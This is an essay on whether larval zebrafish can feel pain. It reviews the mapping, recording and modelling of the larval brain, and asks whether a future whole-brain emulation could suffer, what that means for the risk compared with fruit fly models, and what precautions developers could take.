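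Six-day-old larvae also stop trying to swim for a while when their attempts get them nowhere, a behaviour that Marquez-Legorreta and colleagues studied. In mammals, researchers use a harsher version, called learned helplessness, as a model of depression. An animal that has been given shocks it cannot escape later fails to escape even when it could. Many zebrafish experiments of this kind use older animals because young larvae learn less reliably, according to *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health*.

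A larva that has given up is in an internal state, which is a condition, like hunger, that outlasts its cause and changes how the animal responds. Such states are probably necessary for suffering, because being in pain is more than a single response to a single event. They are not sufficient, since a phone with a low battery dims its screen and shuts down some functions but does not suffer. Finding internal states in six-day-old larvae removes one reason to think that larvae cannot suffer, but does not show that they do.

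### From immaturity to the absence of pain

The NIH bases its argument partly on abilities that young larvae lack and partly on the state of their brains. The first part holds only if an animal that felt a shock would learn to avoid it, or would show its feelings in some other way that experimenters have tested. But a person with severe amnesia may feel the pain of a burn and forget it within minutes.

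A failure to learn is still some evidence against pain, because if pain evolved to teach animals to avoid danger, an animal that couldn't learn would have less use for it. But pain can also help an animal straight away, by making it flee or keep still. Successful learning is also only weak evidence for pain. Even a rodent's spinal cord can learn to avoid a shock after being cut off from the brain, so the larvae that learned to avoid Yang's black floor may have felt nothing.

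The argument from the brain could be much stronger. If pain requires a particular structure, an animal without it can't feel pain, however it behaves. But the NIH guidelines don't name the structure. The lateral pallium is the best candidate for a missing structure, since a five-day-old larva has almost none of it. But it contains the region that resembles the hippocampus, which in mammals is better known for memory than for pain. The region that resembles the amygdala has a more obvious connection with unpleasant feelings, and it grows earlier.

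Key's view is that fish can't feel pain at any age, so the larva's age is irrelevant. Key could accept every finding about larval learning and oxytocin without changing the conclusion. The NIH can't use this view to justify its age limit, because it treats adult fish as possibly able to feel pain. Its position requires that the fish forebrain might produce pain, but only after more than a week of growth. This is possible, and several reviewers do think the upper forebrain plays a central part in fish pain, but nobody has shown that it needs more than a week to develop that role.

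A larva looks more mature on Merker's view, which places the core of consciousness in the midbrain. By five days it can follow moving stripes with its eyes and swim along with a moving scene, and it soon hunts by sight. In the recordings of six-day-old larvae, particular neurons in the optic tectum responded to dark flashes and to shapes that loomed like an approaching predator. The relevant part of the brain is therefore working, but this doesn't settle Birch's question of when the midbrain starts to do what an adult's does. Merker's theory requires the midbrain to combine such information with the body's needs, and the tectum might not do that yet.

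The larva's age matters most under Sneddon's approach, which judges an animal by a list of criteria, because a larva might meet more of them each week. At five days, larvae respond to harm in ways that some painkillers reduce. At seven to ten days, some learn to avoid a shock, and at eight days they learn to flick their tails to get relief from heat. But a tail flick takes little effort, and nobody has shown that larvae in their first week would pass the motivation tests that provide the strongest evidence for pain in adult fish.

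One of these tests could use a chamber like Bretaud's. Researchers could give injured and uninjured five-day-olds a choice between a pleasant compartment and a less pleasant one with a painkiller in the water, then repeat the experiment each week. If only the injured larvae moved to the painkiller, and did so from five days old, anyone who accepts Sneddon's evidence about adults would have little reason to treat larvae differently. If they first did so at three weeks, it would be reasonable to think that pain begins at about that age, provided that the younger larvae could learn where the painkiller was.

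## What has been mapped and simulated of the larval zebrafish brain

As of December 2026, nobody has emulated a larval zebrafish. Researchers have a draft wiring diagram of one six-day-old brain, recordings of neurons firing throughout a living brain, and computer models that reproduce a few of the things a larva does with its eyes. Nobody has published a model that combines all three.

In an ideal project, researchers film the activity of a larva's brain while the fish watches moving patterns and tries to swim. Then they section the same brain and photograph it with an electron microscope. Software traces the nerve fibres and marks the synapses. People check the tracing, because the software often loses a fibre partway and leaves the neuron in pieces. The team then matches the cell bodies in the photographs with those in the film to learn what each neuron connects to and when it fired.

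Modellers then write equations for the neurons, connect them as in the map, and adjust the unknown quantities until the model's activity resembles the activity in the film. Finally, they connect the model to a simulated body in simulated water, because what a fish senses depends on how it moves. For the larva, researchers have done most of the work up to the matching, but they have fitted models only to small circuits, and only one well-known model has a body.

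### The wiring maps

Four whole-brain maps matter most. Hildebrand and colleagues' images were too coarse for tracing every neuron. Svara and colleagues (2022) later imaged a brain finely enough to follow connections nearly everywhere except in the retinas. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail Fish1, which Harvard and Google released the same year. The newest is Fish Fire&Wire, a joint project of Janelia, Harvard and Google.

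| Map | Age of the fish | Cells | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hildebrand and colleagues, 2017 | 5.5 days | Not counted | Larger, insulated fibres only |
| Svara and colleagues, 2022 | 5 days | About 100,000 neurons | Done by software; people still checking in 2025 |
| Fish1, 2025 | 7 days | 187,053 cell bodies, at least 116,000 of them neurons | Done by software, in fragments; people have corrected about 1,500 cells |
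| Fish Fire&Wire, 2026 | 6 days | About 140,000 neurons | Draft; people still checking |

All four fish were at or just past the five-day line where European law starts to protect a larva.

The Fish1 team wanted to identify whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron. Electron microscope images don't normally show this. The two kinds of synapse look different in mammals, but there is no clear rule for telling them apart in zebrafish. So the team bred a larva whose excitatory and inhibitory neurons glowed in different colours, photographed it alive, and found about 41,000 of the glowing cells again in the electron microscope images. Software trained on some of these cells classified synapses correctly 83% of the time. A neuron normally releases the same main transmitter at all its synapses, so the team improved the accuracy by combining the software's predictions along each axon,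 the fibre that carries a neuron's signals away. They could then classify about 21 million of the 30 million synapses between axons and dendrites, the branches that receive signals.

But Fish1's automatic tracing does not contain a single complete neuron, and it links fewer than 2% of the synapses to the cell body that sends the signal. Petkova and colleagues also estimate that about 15% of the marked synapses are not real. Researchers can use Fish1 to work out one circuit at a time, but they cannot yet build a working model of the whole brain from it. On its *Open datasets* page, Google Research also describes Fish1 as "not a comprehensive brain map".

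Completing one cell takes a person between ten minutes and an hour, so completing 116,000 neurons would take one person roughly 10 to 60 years of full-time work. The Fire&Wire team expects to spend about 35 person-years. That is feasible for a large institute, but it explains why the drafts appear long before the finished maps.

One of the circuits the Fish1 team traced bears on pain. It starts from a cluster of excitatory neurons in the midbrain that the team considers analogous to the mammalian periaqueductal gray, which helps control pain and defensive behaviour. By following the cluster's long fibres, the team tested and revised earlier ideas about how it affects a larva's alertness, movement and internal organs under threat. The tracing shows that a seven-day-old larva has such a cluster and where its signals go, but not that the cluster does everything its mammalian counterpart does.

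Fire&Wire covers more of the animal. According to Google Research, it includes nerve cells in the ears, nose and skin as well as the outputs to the muscles, so researchers can follow a signal from sensation to movement. It also includes blood vessels and glia, the non-neuronal cells that support and regulate neurons. Google Research calls it the first complete connectome of a vertebrate, while Janelia writes that the work "is not yet complete". Both can be right because the draft covers the whole brain but people haven't finished correcting it.

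Laboratories can already request the draft if they agree not to submit papers or preprints based on it before 1 December 2027. A laboratory could therefore run a model of the whole brain for a year or more before publishing anything about it.

Early results have been presented at conferences. A Harvard poster, *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra- Regions*, reports long loops in a mapped larval brain between the pallium and the preglomerular complex, which relays sensory signals to the pallium. The poster suggests these may be the fish version of the loops between the thalamus and the cortex in mammals. Key thinks two-way connections of this kind are part of what lets the cortex produce feelings, so the finding removes one of the differences between fish and mammals. But the fish pallium has no cortical layers, and the poster doesn't report how closely the loops resemble those of mammals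 in detail.

*Central nervous system atlas of larval zebrafish* describes the shapes of more than 20,000 neurons, which another group photographed without electron microscopes in over 13,400 larvae and placed in one standard body. The researchers estimate that this covers about a quarter of the excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the brain. The atlas is useful for sorting neurons into types, but it could not be the basis for emulating a particular fish, because its neurons come from thousands of animals.

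### Recordings of activity

The largest public recording is in *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025). It comes from a six-day-old larva that the same three institutions were mapping, apparently the Fire&Wire fish. For two hours the team projected patterns around the larva, such as drifting stripes, moving dots and flashes of light and dark, while its head was fixed and its tail free. The microscope scanned the whole brain about once every 0.9 seconds. The brain stretched and shifted so much during the session that the team had to correct every frame before software could pick out individual cells.

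The recording yielded the activity of 71,721 neurons. That is about half of the 140,000 neurons in the Fire&Wire draft, though it would be most of the brain under the earlier usual estimate of 100,000. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain*, therefore say that they can compare activity and wiring for "a majority" of the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, so this recording would not be enough to check a whole-brain model cell by cell.

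All nine sets of patterns were visual. Of the tasks that Chen and colleagues list, the closest to unpleasant is one that makes a larva give up swimming. Nobody reports heating the larva, putting an irritant in its water or touching it with a needle, so there is no record of what this brain does when something harms the fish.

Recordings also don't show which genes a neuron uses, and these help determine which chemicals it releases and responds to. Marquez-Legorreta and colleagues added this information for 41 genes with a method called WARP, which expands the preserved tissue so that a light microscope can show which genes are active in each cell. They found a group of midbrain neurons, identifiable by their genes, that respond to brightness. WARP doesn't trace wiring, so researchers who want to combine activity, gene and wiring data still have to match cells between different fish. Forty-one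 genes is also a small sample for a brain that uses more than 100 neuropeptides, a family of signalling molecules.

### The models so far

Researchers have built several models of parts of the larval brain, and none has any way of receiving a harmful stimulus.

One of the smallest models comes closest to an emulation. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024), as described by Zanichelli and colleagues, used electron microscopy to map about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a brainstem circuit that holds the eyes still after they move. They turned the map into simple equations in which the strength of a connection depended on the number of synapses. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other larvae. So the wiring of one fish can help predict activity in others, at least in a simple circuit. But this circuit fills about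 2.4% of the brain's volume and is involved only in eye movements.

The best-known model with a body is simZFish, by Liu and colleagues. It reproduces the optomotor response, in which a larva swims in the direction it sees the scene moving, which helps it hold its place in a stream. Three of its makers explain how it works in Robohub's *Simulated zebrafish and a vision-equipped robotic fish* (2026). The simulated fish is 4 mm long, with seven body segments, six motors and two sideways-facing cameras for eyes. Signals pass from the cameras to a model of the pretectum, a visual area that works out which way the scene is moving, and then to units that control when the fish swims and which way it turns. Each unit in the network represents a group of neurons.

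The body affected how the brain model had to be wired. When the team used motion signals from the whole field of view, the signals cancelled out and the model fish stopped responding. It responded again when they used only the lower rear part of the view, which is also the part that drives the response most strongly in real larvae.

In a later test, when the two eyes saw motion in opposite directions, the simulated fish turned sharply but real larvae barely turned. The team then recorded tens of thousands of neurons and found types of pretectal neuron that they had missed. With these neurons added, the simulated fish behaved much more like a real one. It could also find its way upstream in a simulated river, and the same network helped an 80-centimetre robot hold its position in a real one, though only about half of the river trials were usable.

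The simulated fish still can't handle more than a gentle current, and its only sense is sight. It has no skin, so it would not react to hot water.

Another type of model forecasts activity without trying to explain it. In ZAPBench, Lueckmann and colleagues gave several machine learning models a stretch of the recording and had them predict each neuron's activity over the next 30 seconds. Most did better than an average of the neuron's recent activity. But when the models were given only about four seconds of recording, just 53 of 120 runs beat a simple table of each neuron's usual response to the patterns on display by the end of the forecast. The models did better with nearly four minutes of recording.

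Giving the models the activity of other neurons also seemed to do little to improve their predictions, which is odd because neurons mainly respond to one another. The models' errors tended to be larger in the pallium, the region at the centre of the dispute over fish pain. Lueckmann and colleagues don't explain why, but activity there may depend less on what the fish is seeing.

These forecasts are simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, since the models don't include the brain's wiring. The models also can't predict how the larva would respond to harm, because they were never trained on an example of it.

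### Why a good forecast is not enough

A model trained only to forecast brain activity might still learn the brain's actual mechanisms if its forecasts had to be accurate enough. Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested this on simZFish because every connection in it is known, so the answer can be checked. They recorded the 36 units of its brain model while the simulated fish watched four kinds of motion. A language model wrote hundreds of candidate programs to predict the recordings, and a search repeatedly improved the best ones. The researchers used only three kinds of motion in the search and held out the fourth as a test.

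The best program predicted familiar kinds of motion more accurately than every standard forecasting method, but it did badly on a fourth, new kind and inferred the wrong connections between units. The researchers then reran the search, specifying which units connect to which but not how strongly. The resulting program predicted the new kind of motion well and inferred connections close to the real ones, including which were excitatory and which inhibitory.

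The programs also needed data on what the fish was seeing. Without this visual input, even the true model of the circuit made worse predictions than a method that predicted no change, because the model's activity died away.

This is good evidence that modellers will need the wiring map, and that an accurate forecast doesn't show that a model works as the brain does. But the test was much easier than the real task. The researchers had a perfect recording of all 36 units, sampled a thousand times a second, whereas the larva has around 140,000 neurons, and its recording covers about half of them roughly once a second. The larva's wiring map also contains mistakes. A real emulation would therefore probably need other data as well, such as results from experiments in which researchers switch neurons on or off and see what changes.

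### What is still missing

Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on a scale from pure simulation to full emulation. At the emulation end, a model has a complete and checked connectome, many types of cell, connections that grow and disappear, several interacting chemical signaling systems, and neurons modeled with separate parts rather than as single points. No larval zebrafish model comes close to meeting all these criteria, though a faithful copy may not need every one of these details.

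Even so, *The state of brain emulation report 2025 launched*, their team's post announcing the survey, says that neuroscientists are now collecting enough data to emulate brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of fruit flies and larval zebrafish. But the survey itself says that a lack of data still severely limits the models. It recommends collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from the same small animals, then finding out by experiment which details matter. A single graphics processor can already simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, so computing power isn't the obstacle.

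The most obvious gap is the strength of the connections. The 2026 review *Connectomes* explains that modellers usually estimate a connection's strength from its number of synapses, although the two may not be so simply related. They also have to predict whether each connection excites or inhibits, and wrong predictions carry over into the model. Even so, models built from the fruit fly's wiring have correctly predicted which circuits drive feeding and grooming. A similar model of the whole larva is the most likely next step, and it could be useful even if fairly crude. The review describes such a model as a twin of the wiring, run in a single state, rather than a twin of the living brain.

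Chemicals that spread beyond the synapse are harder to include in a model. Zanichelli and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers activated a nematode worm's neurons one at a time and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, partly because neurons release neuropeptides that reach cells they have no synapse with. In larval zebrafish, neurons that release the neuropeptide oxytocin help drive defence against harmful stimuli, so a model based only on synapses might get those responses wrong while handling vision well.

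Models of the larva also leave out glia, although the Fire&Wire images show where they are. The simulated body has no gut, hormones or sense of touch, so the model can't be hungry or physiologically stressed. A wiring map also records connections at only one moment. Eight-day-old larvae can learn to flick their tails for relief from heat, but no substantial dataset shows how their connections change as they learn. An emulation with fixed connections might turn away from heat every time without ever learning where the heat was.

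A whole-brain model built from the Fire&Wire map would include the larva's circuits for responding to harm, whereas simZFish contains only the circuits its builders chose to include. The map also includes the skin's nerve cells, so modellers could stimulate the simulated versions and watch the signal spread. They couldn't check the result against recordings from the same fish, because that fish was recorded only while it was looking at patterns. They could compare it with recordings of other larvae exposed to heat or mustard oil, though individual larvae are wired differently.

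## Whether an emulated larva could suffer, and how big the step from the fly is

Suppose a laboratory turns the finished Fire&Wire map into a working model and stimulates the simulated nerve cells in its skin. The signal reaches the hindbrain, and the simulated tail flicks. If real larvae feel nothing, the model almost certainly feels nothing. Even if they feel pain, it isn't obvious that a computer solving equations about their neurons would.

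### Sandberg's rule

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, calls the moral status of emulated animals uncertain. He proposes a "principle of analogy", under which people should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies and treat it accordingly. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he argues that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse. Experimenters might have to give their emulations virtual painkillers.

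The rule is about how to act and includes no estimate of how likely an emulation is to suffer. Sandberg doubts that people will ever agree on whether software can suffer.

The rule is easy to apply to mice, because laboratories already know how they have to treat a mouse. It is harder to apply to larvae as young as the Fire&Wire fish, because European law and the NIH treat them so differently. Under the same rule, a laboratory that followed European law would think hard before simulating an injury, while one that followed the NIH's view could simulate as many injuries as it liked. People who apply the rule carry over to the emulation whatever they already believe about the animal, including their mistakes.

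### Why a copy might feel what the fish feels

Most of the support for the rule comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. On this view, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes an animal stop what it is doing, try to escape, and learn to avoid the source of injury. The material doesn't matter, just as a clock can run on a spring or a quartz crystal. An emulation should have a state with the same causes and effects because it copies the causal processes inside the brain.

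The philosopher David Chalmers defends this view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace the neurons in someone's brain, one at a time, with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old neurons did. The person talks and behaves the same way throughout. If consciousness needed living cells, it would have to fade or stop during the operation, while the person kept insisting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe.

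A critic can accept the strange result, since the chips would make the person say the same things whatever the person felt. The chips are also separate physical objects that act on one another as neurons do. The thought experiment doesn't show that software on a single processor, which is arranged differently, would work too.

Some philosophers would not require a simulation to copy the brain's workings before treating it as having moral status. *Could a robot feel pain?* (Sharkey, 2024) discusses John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism", the view that we should assume a robot has the moral status of any animal it behaves like. That would protect a simulated larva that darts away from heat only because a programmer wrote a rule for it. It would also make the wiring map irrelevant to the larva's moral status. Sandberg's rule is easier to defend because it covers only models that copy what happens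 inside the animal.

### Why it might not

Opponents of functionalism often compare simulating a brain to simulating the weather. A computer can simulate a storm in full detail without producing any rain. If pain is a process in living tissue, an emulation would likewise represent pain without producing it.

But a simulated pocket calculator really does add, so some things survive simulation. A lot therefore depends on whether pain is more like rain or more like addition. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2022), in *A First Principles Approach to Subjective Experience*, make both kinds of comparison. They suggest that an experience may simply be a kind of neural process, in the way that addition "just is the process of summing", but they also compare the link between feelings and brain processes to the link between water and H2O. An emulated fish would inherit pain on the first comparison and probably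 would not on the second.

People who want to protect fish can still doubt, on biological grounds, that a computer emulation would be conscious. Seth, who argued that we should allow for fish pain wherever doubt remains, has since suggested that consciousness may depend on being alive. A milder biological view is that consciousness depends on the chemistry inside and between cells. On that view, a model that copied the chemistry in enough detail might feel something, even though a model of only the wiring wouldn't.

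The same doubt affects plans to upload people. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, the economist Robin Hanson discusses a *Journal of Philosophy* paper which points out that uploading can't make anyone immortal if uploads aren't conscious. Someone who wrongly assumes that an upload would be conscious could give up their life for nothing. Making the same mistake about an emulated fish would mean losing some computing time and perhaps a few experiments, so it makes sense to take precautions for the fish on weaker evidence.

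Integrated information theory gives a more specific reason for doubt. The theory, founded by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, measures consciousness by how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. Tononi and colleagues apply this measure to the hardware. Each transistor in an ordinary computer responds to only a few others, whatever program the computer runs, so they conclude that even a perfect emulation on such a machine would have almost no consciousness, though a chip with physical circuits wired like the brain might have a good deal.

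Key and colleagues object that Tononi's theory lists the properties of experience without explaining how experience arises. The objection is fair, but they admit that their own theory doesn't explain this either. If Tononi is right, the same model of a larva could be harmless on one machine and a welfare problem on another.

In *No evidence that pain is painful neural process*, a commentary on Key's 2016 article, Manzotti (2016) argued that nobody has shown any structure in the mammalian brain to be sufficient for pain. A structure that mammals need for pain might therefore be unnecessary in other animals, which helps the case for pain in fish. Manzotti was not writing about emulation, but his argument weakens the case for pain in emulations, because if no structure is enough to produce pain, copying one can't guarantee it. He also thinks that consciousness involves the world around the brain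 as well as the brain itself. On that view, an emulated larva in a virtual tank lacks much of what made the original's experience possible.

*Robot fish do not need sentience* (Chella, 2016) points out that engineers build robot fish that swim well without anything like thought, by coupling the body tightly to the water. It is hard to say what feeling would add to such a robot. This is a good reason not to treat lifelike swimming as a sign of feeling, but it is a weaker argument against feeling in emulations, because nobody designs an emulation to swim well by the easiest route. If feeling affects how a real larva's brain works, a faithful copy has to reproduce that effect. Otherwise, the copy's behaviour can't show whether it feels anything.

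### What Key's condition means for a computer

Key's clause about "functionally analogous counterparts" did not make clear whether a computer model could have such counterparts. Key's later work with Zalucki and Brown comes closer to an answer because it replaces the list of cortical features with a list of computations.

They explain the idea with a smoke alarm. When the detector senses smoke, it signals the alarm to sound, but nothing in the device keeps track of this. They then add a second circuit that gets the same signal and learns to predict what the alarm will do. A comparator checks each prediction against the real output and sends back the error, which the second circuit uses to improve. In their terms, the device now has a basic, unconscious awareness of its own processing, and the more accurate its predictions, the more awareness it has.

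Pain needs at least one more layer, a circuit that predicts the second circuit's predictions and takes in information from the rest of the brain. In people, the proposal places the two predicting circuits in the secondary touch area and the back of the insula, and the comparator in the front of the insula.

Key and colleagues define awareness for any system, "artificial or biological", and require no particular anatomy as long as some set of circuits does the necessary computations. A faithful emulation does the same computations as the brain it copies, so it should get the same result as the original on this test. An emulated mouse would pass, but an emulated fly would fail, because Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, looked for these circuits in the fruit fly's brain and concluded that it lacks them. They accept that their model may be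 deficient, or that biologists may not know enough about insect wiring. Once the larval map is finished, they could look for the same circuits in a fish.

But passing the test isn't enough for feeling. Key and colleagues say only that an animal can't feel anything without these circuits, and they don't say what else feeling requires. There must be something else, because an electronics student could build the smoke alarm with both extra layers, and hardly anyone would worry about hurting it. So Key could accept that an emulated mouse does everything a mouse's cortex does and still deny that it is in pain.

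Under their account, if a developer added predicting circuits to an emulated larva to make it learn faster, the altered model would meet a condition that, according to Key, no living fish meets. Sandberg's rule wouldn't help here, because it compares an emulation with the animal it copies, and the altered model would no longer copy any animal.

### Which parts the model needs

A model of vision and swimming, such as simZFish, is the easiest case, because it has no sense that could detect an injury. None of its states plays any of the roles that functionalists associate with pain. Even someone who is sure that adult fish suffer has little reason to worry that such a model does.

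Leaving the skin and the nerve cells that detect harm out of a whole-brain model, however, doesn't guarantee that there is no pain. Pain can arise without those cells, as it does in some people with complete spinal injuries. Key also notes that some disorders of the nervous system cause pain with no outside stimulus. The whole-brain map includes the habenula, the midbrain cluster that resembles the periaqueductal gray, and the oxytocin neurons that respond to harm, and abnormal activity could start in these by itself.

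Including the nerve cells doesn't guarantee pain either. The drug AS1 acts through dopamine receptors to make larvae swim towards heat they would normally avoid. A model built only from synapses has no dopamine spreading between its cells, so it might carry the signal correctly from skin to tail but miss the stage at which the larva's brain treats heat as bad. If unpleasantness depends on that stage, the model would have nociception without pain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most models leave out chemical signals of this kind, and that researchers can track only a small fraction of the hundreds that exist. The brain processes that matter most for suffering may therefore be among the last that models include.

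Incomplete brains can also behave in misleading ways. *Designing Brains for Pain* (Key and Brown, 2018) describes old experiments in which octopuses got an electric shock whenever they accepted the wrong object. Intact octopuses learned to push the object away. After surgeons removed one group of brain lobes, an octopus would flee from the shock while still clutching the object. Key and Brown conclude that pain doesn't drive this kind of learning in octopuses. An incomplete model of a larva might likewise keep some reactions to harm and lose others, so a developer who tested only one reaction could draw the wrong conclusion.

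No model of any animal meets Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum standard for an emulation, which includes connections that grow and disappear. If Sandberg's rule covered only models that met this standard, a laboratory could avoid the rule by leaving out the growth of new connections. That would be safe only if this growth were necessary for pain, and nobody knows whether it is. If the mechanism of pain is simple enough for a small fish's brain, as Haikonen thinks possible, an incomplete model of that brain might also include it.

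In Gizmodo, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger suggests that the first conscious machines would probably have all kinds of deficits and suffer from them, with nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. Errors in a larval model could easily cause such deficits, because modellers have to predict whether each synapse excites or inhibits and will get some wrong. Fruit flies that lost inhibitory cells after an amputation tried to escape from warmth that other flies tolerated. A model with too little inhibition in the circuits that respond to harm might likewise try to escape from ordinary water for as long as it ran.

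A live larva in that condition would eventually become exhausted or die. A model has no such limit unless someone adds one, and a hundred copies could run overnight. The problem might not be obvious on a screen, because larvae that have given up trying to swim stay still.

On the other hand, a badly broken model may be less likely to feel anything. People usually lose consciousness when activity runs out of control across the whole brain, as in a major epileptic seizure. A model with only one or two small errors is probably more worrying, because it would do most of what the fish's brain does but be unable to calm itself.

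### A worked comparison

The numbers below are invented to show how much each assumption in these views matters, and nobody named here has endorsed them. The first table gives the probability that each live animal can feel pain. On a view like Sneddon's, the larva gets a high probability because it responds to harm and to painkillers much as adults do. On a view like Key's, flies and fish both lack the necessary circuits. On the precautionary view, the larva's vertebrate brain raises the probability somewhat and its age lowers it.

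| View | Fly | Larva | Mouse | Step from fly to larva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Sneddon's | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 3.5-fold |
| Like Key's | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.95 | None |
| Precautionary | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1.75-fold |

Birch's categories would put the adult fly ahead of the larva. But they reflect how good the evidence is as well as how likely sentience is, so someone could accept them and still choose the numbers in the bottom row.

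An emulation might not inherit an animal's capacity to suffer. If the chance that it does is 0.3 for every species, all the risks are lower, but the larva's is still 3.5 times the fly's on a view like Sneddon's. General doubts about whether computers can feel therefore don't change the relative size of the step from fly to larva.

The step does change if the models differ in quality. People have fully corrected several wiring maps of the adult fly, while the larval map is a draft. Suppose the chance of inheritance is 0.3 for the fly and only 0.1 for the larva:

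| View | Emulated fly, 0.3 | Emulated larva, 0.3 | Emulated larva, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Sneddon's | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Like Key's | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Precautionary | 0.06 | 0.105 | 0.035 |

Now the larva is barely riskier than the fly on a view like Sneddon's, at 0.07 against 0.06, and less risky on the other two views. But as people correct the map and modellers add the missing chemistry, the larva's chance of inheritance should rise towards the fly's, and the step should grow back. The risk could rise over several years of software updates, rather than jump on the day someone launches the first vertebrate emulation.

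A reader who can't choose between the views can average them. Someone who gives Key's view a weight of 80% and Sneddon's 20% gets 0.048 for the live fly and 0.148 for the live larva, which is still a threefold step. Key's view adds almost nothing to either number, so the ratio between them comes mostly from Sneddon's, despite its smaller weight. The step would disappear only if the reader were nearly certain that Key is right.

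The chance that an emulation inherits the capacity for pain may also depend on why someone thinks fish feel pain. Suppose a person is evenly split between two views. If feeling depends only on computation, they give the fly a 0.3 chance of feeling pain, the larva 0.4, and a good emulation of either a 0.6 chance of inheriting the capacity. If it depends on details of vertebrate cells, they give the fly 0.05, the larva 0.7, and an emulation no chance of inheriting it. Averaged over the two views, the chance of feeling pain is 0.175 for the live fly and 0.55 for the live larva, about three times as high. For the emulations, the averages are 0.09 and 0.12, so the larva's is only a third higher.

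This seems to me the most important result of the exercise.

The strongest reason for ranking fish above flies is the biology fish share with us, but an emulation may leave most of it out.

These figures give only the probability of suffering, and welfare risk also depends on how bad the suffering would be and how much of it there is. On a view like Sneddon's with equal inheritance, a laboratory that ran a fly model five times as often as another ran a larva model would cause more expected suffering, if the pain were equally bad. Computing is cheap enough for the number of runs to matter more than the choice of species.

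### What a developer could do

The simplest precaution is to leave out the pathways that carry signals of harm. A developer could delete the simulated nerve cells that respond to heat and irritants, or never connect them to the simulated body. Leaving them out would have very little effect on a study of vision.

Other teams would lose the main benefit of the work if they left out the pain pathways. An emulation could replace live larvae in a search for new painkillers only if it had those pathways. These pathways are hard to isolate, too. Many of the fibres that carry pain in people also respond to harmless warmth and touch, and the larva's oxytocin neurons affect both its appetite and its defence against harm. Cutting the input from the body would not rule out pain, which can arise without it. Doing so is still a sensible default for a first model, because it removes the most likely cause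 of suffering and a developer can reverse it later.

A developer who needs those pathways could limit how long the model spends in a bad state. The software could track activity in the habenula and in the neurons that respond to harm, and stop the run if that activity stayed above the range seen in undisturbed larvae. The developer could also cap the number of copies and avoid restarting the model from states saved while it was reacting to an injury.

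Limits of this kind would catch runaway activity more reliably than they would catch suffering, because nobody knows what a bad state looks like in a larva's brain. The habenula might be active for other reasons, and an emulated larva that had given up might look calm.

Sandberg's virtual painkillers raise a similar problem. Unless the model includes opioid receptors, giving it morphine only means lowering some of the model's numbers. But a developer can choose exactly where to lower them, which a vet can't do. Blocking nociceptive signals where they enter the brain should work whether fish feel pain in the midbrain or the pallium, but it would also prevent experiments on how the brain processes those signals.

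Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, calls for an ethics of virtual laboratory animals and suggests that an experiment too painful for a live animal may be too painful for its emulation. Someone has to judge this before the experiment starts, and a good time would be before the first closed-loop run, in which the model's movements change what it senses next. From then on, the model can make escape movements that fail to get it away from a stimulus. Reviewers could ask what harmful stimuli the team plans to use, how many runs it needs and what would make the team stop.

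But a closed loop isn't necessary for suffering. A paralysed person can be in pain without being able to do anything about it, and a model with no body might be in pain too. So if a whole-brain model is going to receive a harmful stimulus before the loop is closed, review should come before that run. Animal care committees have no authority over software and little experience of it. Some developers would probably avoid review by working where it isn't required, and anyone with a suitable graphics processor could run a model once it was public.

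The teams behind Fire&Wire are in a better position than any committee to set rules for emulations. They already restrict what laboratories can publish from the draft map, and could also require an outside review of whole-brain models before anyone simulates an injury. Some researchers would object to the extra work on behalf of an animal that may feel nothing, and the requirement would have little effect once the map became freely available.
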